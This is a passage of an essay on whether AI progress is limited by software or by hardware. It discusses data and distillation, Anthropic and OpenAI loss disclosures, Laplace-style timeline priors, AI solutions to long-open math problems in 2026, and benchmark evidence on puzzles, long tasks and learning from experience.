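Epoch AI's reviewer, drawing mainly on an argument by Beren Millidge, thought that most of the software gain might come from better data instead of better algorithms. Early language models learned from whatever text developers could collect from the web. Developers now filter that text heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add large amounts of synthetic text, which other AI models write to teach particular skills. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data and on the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than a billion dollars in revenue.

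A technique called distillation trains a small model to imitate a bigger one, giving it much of the bigger model's ability with much less compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT, and its training took about 3% of the compute.

Better data also explains why models improved a lot in the year before the review, when their training compute grew little. Innovations that help only at larger scale would have brought few new gains that year, while better data could have improved models without more compute.

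The case is incomplete. Some of the studies that found fast progress had tried to exclude distilled models. Careful selection of web text also seems to have limited effects, since most of the older web datasets that Gundlach and colleagues cite are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Larger gains would have to come from synthetic data and text aimed at particular skills.

Software progress can also look greater than it is when developers train a small model on a large model's outputs. They usually count only the computation used to train the small model, leaving out what was used to train the large model and generate its outputs. DistilBERT, for example, took little computation to train partly because BERT had already been trained.

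### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Until late 2026, outsiders had to estimate almost all of this from the models that companies released. Then the two leading American developers published internal measurements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave OpenAI's figures for loss after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Less than two weeks later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

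According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI ability in recent years, so much so that the compute in a training run is a poor guide to how able the model is. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thought that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single training run. Anthropic's operation count includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that because the claim covers only "most" models, the very largest, such as Fable 5.2, may have used more.

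The loss figures show one software advance unusually clearly. A Chinese report on Kaplan's article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), set them beside scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so only models from the same company are comparable by loss:

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Ability score |
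|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o, even though it predicted text no better after pretraining. The difference came from later reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI used it to teach o1 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5, a larger model, predicted text better than o1 but still scored lower, so in this case a new method did more than a bigger pretraining run.

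OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the later stages of training. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the independent evaluator METR, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Larger training runs, better data or better algorithms can all reduce loss, so we cannot tell from the speed-up alone which of these was responsible. OpenAI also measured the loss on a small sample of its own computer code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement.

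Compute still matters. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic needs it for experiments, generating synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A total for the final training run leaves out the experiments Anthropic ran to learn how to train the model so cheaply.

### Did AI ever have two separate limits?

In the scenario described by the 2010 argument, computers improved steadily while researchers struggled to find the right ideas. But researchers needed large amounts of compute to find out which of the ideas behind today's AI worked.

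Some algorithms, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, show their full value only in large models. Epoch AI's reviewer thought that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, although the same training became very important for models as large as GPT-4. People had, to some extent, thought of the idea years earlier, but they needed a large model to see its value. The transformer's full advantage also couldn't be seen on a small machine. Gundlach and colleagues even raise the possibility of algorithms that make small models worse and large ones better, which no small experiment would reveal.

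Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) wrote that researchers supply ideas and need compute to test them, so a shortage of either makes the other less useful. Chan and colleagues noted that it is still unclear whether the tests must keep growing along with the models.

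Software also makes some of the growth in compute possible. As *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, it takes a lot of work to keep the chips busy as they get faster and developers connect more of them. If engineers keep a cluster ten times the size running as efficiently as the old one, the statistics show ten times more compute and no software progress. The measured split between hardware and software therefore counts some software work as hardware, in addition to counting some of what larger computers made possible as software.

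This history makes a huge hardware overhang seem less likely. If researchers can recognise the important ideas only on big machines, the ideas will tend to come soon after the machines do. A very large overhang would require an idea that makes an enormous difference but that somebody could have tested many years earlier with little computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found nothing like that among the refinements they tested, most of which gave less than a twofold gain on small models. But they could test only existing ideas, and all the ones they tested belong to one approach to AI. Their experiments would not have revealed such an idea from outside that approach.

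## What does it show that many researchers have tried and failed?

Decades of failed attempts show that the missing software was not easy to find. They are much weaker evidence about whether finding it will take 20 more years or 200, especially if the early attempts lacked the computing power to succeed.

Sandberg made the point in a parenthesis in *Why early singularities are softer*, but the argument behind it is serious. Whoever worked out how to build human-level AI could expect fame and a great deal of money, and thousands of able people had looked for a way since a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field in 1956. If an easy way existed, one of them would probably have found it. Nobody had, so there probably wasn't one.

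How much the failures matter depends on what people mean by saying that the software limits can be removed now. If they mean that existing machines could run a human-level AI once somebody wrote the program, the failures are almost irrelevant, because a program can be possible without anyone having found it. If they mean that ordinary research will soon succeed, the failures are a reason for some doubt. They count most against the claim that one more effort would bring the breakthrough noticeably sooner. If 100 people join a search in which thousands have failed, they will probably not be the ones who succeed, unless they have something the others lacked.

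### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn a run of successes or failures into a probability. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each trial has the same chance of success, and that at the start every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* trials with *s* successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then

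(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

If all the trials have failed, this is 1/(*n* + 2). Treating each year of AI research as a trial, there were 54 failures between 1956 and 2010, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/56, or just under 2%. Statisticians call this the hazard rate, meaning the chance that something happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. It falls a little with every failure, to 1/57 after another year and 1/58 after that. The chance that all of the next 30 years fail is

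55/56 × 56/57 × … × 84/85 = 55/85,

or about 65%, because nearly all the numbers cancel. That leaves a 35% chance of success by 2040. Over 20 years, the time that the hardware argument allows for software in Shulman and Sandberg's abstract, the chance is 27%.

In general, the chance of success within *m* more years is *m*/(*n* + 1 + *m*). It reaches one half when *m* is *n* + 1, which in 2010 meant waiting until 2065. Each further year of failure makes that wait a year longer.

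Counting years gives 1960, when very few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2009. If we instead count years of work by individual researchers, *n* is large, and the chance of success by the time total effort has doubled is *n*/(2*n* + 1), or almost exactly half. The number of people in computer science had grown about 20-fold in the 40 years before Sandberg's talk. If AI research had grown at that rate, about 8% a year, total effort was doubling roughly every nine years, and the rule gave even odds of success by 2019 instead of 2065. But it would also have given even odds for each of the four nine-year periods before 2010, and under the rule there was only a 1 in 16 chance that all four would pass without success. This is a reason to suspect that the rule is too optimistic.

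The same calculation gives rough odds for the kind of special effort Sandberg doubted. A project that adds 1% to all the research done so far has about a 1% chance of finding the answer, and one that doubled the total would have an even chance. The even chance holds only if a year of a researcher's work achieves as much in a crash programme as in a search spread over decades, which Sandberg denied.

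### Davidson's repair

Laplace's rule starts from the absurd assumption that the first trial has a 50% chance of success. If each year counts as one trial, the rule would have given human-level AI in 1956 a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a discussion on LessWrong, adds that later attempts should have better chances than earlier ones because technology improves.

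*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes the dependence on the unit of time. After *n* years without success, it gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m*) over the next *m* years. For the 30 years after 2010 that is 36% instead of 35%, so by then the unit made little difference, much less than the unrealistic starting point did.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, therefore let the user choose the starting point. The method needs four inputs: the date when the count begins, what counts as a trial, the chance that the first trial succeeds, and how firmly one believes in that chance. If the first trial has a chance of 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the next has a chance of

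1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

A larger *v* means a firmer initial belief, so failures change it more slowly. Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Davidson also preferred a *v* of about 1, but a far larger *N*.

To choose *N*, Davidson looked at how long other ambitious projects had taken. Eleven great goals that scientific fields had reached took a median of 75 years, but that list leaves out the fields that failed. After allowing for them, Davidson conservatively estimated a first-year chance of 1 in 300. Inventions that transform work and society as deeply as human-level AI might are rare, which suggested a ceiling of about 1 in 130. The best data come from mathematics, where AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year, though Davidson doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building an AI. Davidson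 acknowledged that none of these comparisons is strong, and chose a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the central value.

With those starting points, and with *v* set to 1, the position in 2010 looks like this:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance for the next year, after 54 failures | Chance of success by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/56 | 35% |
| 1/100 | 1/154 | 16% |
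| 1/300 | 1/354 | 8% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,054 | 3% |

In the third row, 54 years of failure reduce the yearly chance by only 15%, so nearly all the pessimism comes from the starting estimate. Someone who thought in 2010 that human-level AI was centuries away must have believed this mainly for reasons other than the failures. Davidson drew a similar conclusion about the failures up to 2020.

Davidson also tried counting effort, treating each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial, so each trial takes more work than the last. AI research seemed to be growing by about 11% a year, much faster than American research in general, and this raised the central estimate for success by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in the compute used for the largest training run raised it to 15%. None of these figures account for how capable AI systems had become by 2021, let alone since, so they are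 only a starting point for a forecast today.

### From "hard" to "later" and "sharper"

A simpler calculation shows which beliefs the failures should change. Suppose that somebody in 1956 thought it equally likely that the yearly chance of success was 10%, 1% or 0.1%. After 54 failures, the probabilities should be:

| Yearly chance of success | Belief in 1956 | Belief in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 0.2% |
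| 1% | 33% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 62% |

The failures almost rule out the possibility that the problem is easy, so Sandberg was right that the job was not "easily doable". They are much weaker evidence on whether it takes about a century or about a thousand years.

In the 2010 argument, a harder problem delays the breakthrough, and the delay makes it sharper. By Laplace's rule, there was an even chance in 2010 that the search would last more than another 55 years. If the power of hardware doubled every two years for that long, it would grow more than a hundred-million-fold. Moore's law probably won't last that long, but on this argument each year without success still makes a sudden breakthrough somewhat more likely relative to a gradual one.

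This step depends on having no idea how hard the problem could be. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an article from the Global Priorities Project, assumes that people solve a problem completely once the resources they have put into it reach some threshold, and not at all before then. If nobody knows even roughly how large the threshold is, a natural assumption is that every doubling of resources has the same chance of reaching it. Suppose the answer must come before total effort has grown another thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings. The next doubling then has a 1 in 10 chance of success, not 1 in 2. If it fails, the one after that has a 1 in 9 chance, because only nine doublings remain. Failure still means that the problem was harder than one might have hoped, but now it also leaves fewer doublings before the answer must come.

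There might be an upper limit of this kind for AI, at least on the compute needed. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of it, and Davidson used an estimate that the nervous systems of all the animals involved performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 10²⁷, some 47 doublings fewer. An upper limit that far away hardly helps with planning, and it assumes somebody could set up the right kind of artificial evolution.

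Counting failures also ignores partial success. If human-level AI needs six discoveries in a fixed order and researchers had made five of them by 2010, the count would still be 54 failures, the same as if they had made none. Davidson tested models with several such steps, in which the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, the models' estimates were within a factor of two of the simpler method's, because they contained no information about how many steps were left. Requiring discoveries in sequence therefore makes little difference to the estimate unless somebody can tell which discoveries are still missing.

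### Did the early attempts have a fair chance?

A failed attempt is evidence against an idea only if the idea could have worked under the conditions of the attempt. Many ideas that failed before 2010 could not have worked at the time, and neural networks are the clearest example.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simple neural network, the perceptron, in 1958. It attracted great excitement, but in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not learn some simple distinctions, and most researchers turned to other methods. Interest revived in the 1980s, when researchers popularised a practical way to train networks with several layers. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used this method to train a network to read handwritten postcodes. But networks did poorly on harder tasks, and by 2000 much of the field had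 given up on them again.

When Sandberg gave the talk in 2010, a list of failed approaches could reasonably have included neural networks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics chips made for computer games. In a competition to name the objects in photographs, a combination of such networks left the right answer out of its five best guesses about 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. The researchers had introduced some useful improvements, but the basic design and the training method were more than 20 years old. The main changes were far more data and far more computing power.

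This affects when the count of failures should begin. Davidson considered starting in 2000 instead of 1956, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Counting from 2000, there had been only ten failures by 2010, and Laplace's rule gives a 73% chance of success by 2040 instead of 35%. If the first-year chance is set at 1 in 300, the later start raises the result only from 8% to 9%, because people who expect a long search learn little from its early years.

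The later start is clearly the right one for the question of a late singularity. A breakthrough counts as late only if it comes well after the hardware is affordable, so failures before then are very weak evidence of how long the delay will be. In 2010, Sandberg had about ten relevant years of failure to go on rather than 54.

Conditions have also been changing faster. Davidson counts about 59 doublings between the compute one dollar would buy in 1956 and the largest training run by 2020, or a little under one a year. GPT-6 Astra took about 3,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, the largest model in that count. That is another 11 or 12 doublings in six years, about twice the earlier pace. An idea that failed in 2019 may already deserve another attempt.

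Researchers also sometimes overlook an idea they could have used. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gives the example of the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, its central mechanism. If Douglas is right, "somebody would have done it" is not always true. But the oversight lasted only two years in a busy field, which is far too short for a large hardware overhang to build up.

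### Old problems that AI solved in 2026

Mathematics offers a more direct test of what repeated failure shows, because many of its problems have a long record of failed attempts by able people. In 2026, AI systems solved a number of these problems.

One was the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat sheet. Erdős conjectured that the number could grow only very slightly faster than *n* itself. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. The model showed that for some fixed ε greater than zero there are ever larger arrangements with at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, people had written many papers on the problem but made little progress. After 79 years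 of failure, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of a solution in 2026 at about 1 in 80.

In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed in a small region around any point. The conjecture was that the whole map could then be reversed. In Fable's example, which has three variables, the determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different points map to the same point, so the map can't be reversed. Terence Tao explained the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. A person can check it very quickly, but a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it, because more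 than a thousand terms have to cancel. The conjecture is still open for two variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the example with proof-checking software on the day it was announced. They noted that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had prompted the question.

In November, OpenAI's AI systems settled two questions about linear programming that Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, called the two big open problems in optimization. Linear programming means finding the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, when all the costs and limits are linear. Efficient methods have existed since 1979, but their guaranteed limit on the number of steps depends on how many digits the input numbers have. The AI found a strongly polynomial algorithm, which has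 a limit on arithmetic steps that doesn't depend on the number of digits. It also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which would have guaranteed short routes along the edges between corners of many-sided shapes in high dimensions. Specialists had not agreed on which answer to expect, and most would not have bet either way. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) recalls the 16 "polymath" projects of 2009 to 2021, in which mathematicians worked on hard problems together online. One of these projects had tried to settle the conjecture and failed.

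There have been many similar cases. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 103 groups of results, in 188 papers, that an internal OpenAI model had produced by early October in computer science, combinatorics and related fields. An OpenAI model also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. Scientific American reported that proof-checking software had certified the result. The problem had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000, and Patel says the AI needed 88 hours. For decades this problem, too, had offered large rewards and attracted many able researchers, which are the two facts behind Sandberg's inference.

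AI succeeded on the unit distance problem, where specialists had failed, mostly through persistence with known tools. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that AI systems can explore difficult approaches for longer than people "without getting overwhelmed". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Thomas Bloom, an expert on Erdős's problems, took a similar view of an AI proof of another problem, which was 50 years old. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, he complained that AI proofs often take ideas from published work without citing it. If these experts are right, the necessary ideas were available but nobody had spent long enough putting them together, and the earlier failures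 had led people to overestimate how hard the problems were.

Laplace's rule went wrong here because the searchers changed. In mid-2025 the best models were solving five of the six problems at a mathematics contest for school students (Fortune, 2026), so none of the earlier failures involved anything like the AI of 2026. The searchers for better AI methods have also changed. In 2010 Sandberg could count only attempts by people, but by 2026 AI systems were taking part.

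### P versus NP, and the problems nobody announced

When OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown added that the company had tried other major problems "without success", as Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Nobody outside the company knows how many it tried, so the ten solutions do not give a success rate.

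The most important problem in theoretical computer science is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open at the start of December 2026. Almost all specialists believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it in more than 50 years. There is also better evidence of difficulty than these failures. Since 1975 theorists have proved that several broad families of techniques cannot settle the question, so a proof needs an approach that avoids all of those obstacles.

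The failure to find the missing AI software is less discouraging than the failure to resolve P versus NP, because no theorem rules out reaching human-level AI with today's methods, and the human brain shows that such intelligence is physically possible. But nobody can state the AI problem as precisely as P versus NP or the unit distance problem.

### How far do these results carry over to AI research?

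Mathematical results are unusually easy to check. A model can try thousands of arguments and discard those that fail, and a person or a proof checker can then confirm the answer. Whether AI can find missing AI software in the same way depends partly on whether AI research has equally good tests.

Patel argues that it does, and that the recent results matter even more for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories, and Patel quotes Toby Ord's view that there is very little evidence that AI can supply them. AI developers mainly want a method that works, whether or not anyone understands it. They can test a new design by measuring how well a model built with it predicts text it has not seen. They could also test how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

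Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, objected that the hard part is defining the measure, because researchers have to turn a vague goal into a score that a system can't raise by cheating. Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that real advances in learning methods improve results on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and making images. Patel also paid for a study of pretraining from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better network designs. Most of the gain from better data came from improved filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without being experts in anything else.

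Wu's objection still matters. Prediction loss is the cleanest of Patel's measures, but it would not have shown one of the most important recent advances, since OpenAI's o1 was far more able than GPT-4o even though both had the same loss after pretraining. Researchers noticed the gain because they also had mathematics and programming problems with answers they could check. An ability without a good test, such as judging which research question is worth years of work, could stay weak for a long time without anyone knowing which changes would improve it.

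Some ideas in AI research are also harder to test than a mathematical result. Anyone with a computer can check Fable's three-variable map in moments, whereas some ideas for training AI show their value only in a large model, which can take months to train. An AI can still run many small experiments to choose which ideas to test in a large model. But it cannot make thousands of full-scale attempts as easily as it can try thousands of proofs, so persistence should help it less in the parts of AI research where small experiments are misleading.

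## Which software limits remain in 2026, and which have fallen?

AI systems can now solve unfamiliar puzzles about as efficiently as people, and they do long tasks far better than they did a year ago. They are still poor at improving with practice, learning from few examples and judging which research is worth doing. Researchers have called each of these five abilities decisive, and several doubted that bigger versions of the same models would ever gain them.

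Some of the doubters had helped to create modern AI. In September 2025 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Patel that language models imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions. In October Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained to Patel that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) could not remember what their users taught them. He expected this and their other weaknesses to take about a decade to fix. In November Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet, said that models generalise much worse than people, so they cope badly with anything unlike their training. Yann LeCun had argued for years that a machine cannot learn how the world works from text alone.

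If Shulman and Sandberg were right, more compute alone should not have removed these limits, so it matters how each one fell. A new method that suddenly made existing models much better would also be a small example of what they expected.

### Unfamiliar problems

The best-known test of unfamiliar problems is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. A player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, but no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player must work out by experiment what the squares represent, how each action changes them and what counts as winning. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people can solve all of them. To score 100%, an AI must complete every level in no more actions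 than the median person who completed it.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.51%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and became the first model to reach 100% on the adapted one, a result that TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reported. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, at 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

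The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, while the adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses conversations that grow too long. For GPT-6 Astra, this difference affected the score far more than its reasoning setting did. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the adapted setup and 35.2% on the standard one. Its main remaining obstacle was losing track of its earlier work.

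OpenAI had found the same thing with the previous model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that no leading model had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its conversations.

Zeng and colleagues got even more from the same model by changing its harness, the program that controls what the model sees and which tools it can use. Their harness has the model write the game's rules as a computer program, checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and plans by running the program. On the games that ARC Prize has made public, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. The comparison somewhat overstates the harness's benefit, because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to replay games that had gone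 badly, and kept the better score. They could also study the public games while designing the harness. But those advantages probably don't explain most of such a large rise.

This looks like a small hardware overhang, since the chips and the trained model already existed and a better way of using them brought a sudden jump. But the jump came only four months after the test appeared, and GPT-5.6 Sol was itself new, so spare hardware had little time to build up.

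GPT-6 Astra then did part of the harness's job unaided. In its notes, it invented a compact algebra for each game to record where objects were and which moves to make in what order. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating" but complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how the system worked. The newsletter Latent Space called the model OpenAI's "first Stargate and lightly looped supermodel". Stargate is OpenAI's programme of giant data centres, and "looped" probably means that the network passes information through some of its layers more than once. If so, the model combined more compute with a new design, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

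ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Entrants to its annual competition must run their systems offline on limited hardware. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and the best entry in the equivalent contest for ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems. It used an open language model from China with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four modest graphics chips. Several agents wrote and tested programs that might solve each puzzle, and another agent checked and revised their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder credited to many complementary choices rather than any single idea. Its low running cost does not mean that compute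 was unimportant, because it started with a large model that somebody else had trained at great expense.

In January 2026 the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) still described AI reasoning as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that models reasoned well only about things their training had covered. Later scores make that much harder to defend for puzzles with fixed rules, though it may still be true of messier problems. ARC Prize itself said that GPT-6 Astra's result did not prove human-level AI, because every game has a definite goal and the same action always has the same effect. Developers may also have trained their newer models on similar games.

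### Long tasks

Small errors add up over a long task. If a job has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, but never corrects its mistakes, it will finish the job correctly only about 60% of the time. To do better, it must make fewer errors or correct them.

The Remote Labor Index measures this on real freelance work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes its 240 projects, which came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000, an average of $600 each. They include architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. The score is the share of projects where people judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's.

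When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than 16-fold in 13 months, but the best agent still fails most projects.

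The July round combined newer models with better harnesses, so neither explains the whole gain. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% in that round, about half of Fable 5's score, which suggests that the model mattered a great deal. The gain came on work such as building plans and animations, which nobody can check automatically the way a computer checks a proof. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and programming relied on such checks, but models have also improved at work that needs a human judge, whether through training on similar projects or through skills that carry over from programming.

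Doing a task once is easier than doing it every time. In June 2026 Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, reported in *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* that Fable 5 succeeded in all five attempts on 57.8% of office tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt at every task would get about the same result, since 0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59. A 10% failure rate would be tolerable for a first draft but not for paying invoices.

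Agents have more trouble when their instructions change during the day. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models worked through simulated nine-hour workdays and had to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 other models completed fewer than 20%. This gap makes it unlikely that a fundamental obstacle holds back all current models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, wrote that he thought Fable 5.2 was "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He added that its remaining gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer about simple errors.

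### Learning from experience

People get better at a job by doing it, which researchers call continual learning. Today's language models have no obvious way to do this, because their weights stay fixed after training. An agent can carry experience from one task to the next only in notes or in earlier text it can still see. In a 2025 essay, Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

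Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether models could improve at a game by playing it repeatedly and taking notes. In the game, Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness using a deck of cards. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned much about it in training. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played the opening part 30 times in a row. Only the last six games counted towards the result, and Epoch AI encouraged the models to take notes and learn from their mistakes in the first 24. Their scores did not improve, and stayed far below that of one experienced human player, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

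The models kept making the same mistakes. Threats in the game remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert deals with the threats first, loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day. Someone who plays at random loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 went straight for their objectives and left the threats in place, so they lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds. They also hardly experimented with their decks. A player can choose among 32 broad types of deck, and the best may score twice as much as the worst, but each model used one type for at least half of its practice games.

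Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide from an experienced player. They reached only two to three and a half more objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped them more. The models evidently benefited from good advice that they could not work out themselves. *SkillLearnBench*, a test from April 2026, found a similar gap on practical tasks. Agents used four methods to write reusable instructions from their own experience, and the results fell well short of instructions written by people. The gap may shrink as models improve, since *ContinualSkillBench* found that stronger models benefited more reliably from maintaining a collection of such instructions.

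These results seem to conflict with the success on ARC-AGI-3, where agents learned each game's rules as they played. Frieder's system did this entirely through notes, keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful programs. The likely explanation is that each action in those games always has the same effect, so one experiment can settle a rule. In a card game, a good decision can turn out badly, and a weak deck's faults may appear only after hours of play. Learning from experience then requires weighing many unclear results, as it does in most jobs.

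Better training can hide a model's inability to learn by practice without removing it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that within six months the best models had gone from struggling at Slay the Spire, another card game, to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The improvement came from newer models, and people have written a great deal about the game. Epoch AI thought that focused training would probably raise scores on Earthborne Rangers too. That would help with one game, but an agent would still be unable to learn an unfamiliar job by practice.

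Of the five limits, continual learning is the one for which the case that a new idea is needed is strongest, but the evidence is a little old. Several stronger models have appeared since Epoch AI tested these three, and Epoch AI acknowledged that other tools or harnesses might reveal abilities it had missed.

### Learning from few examples

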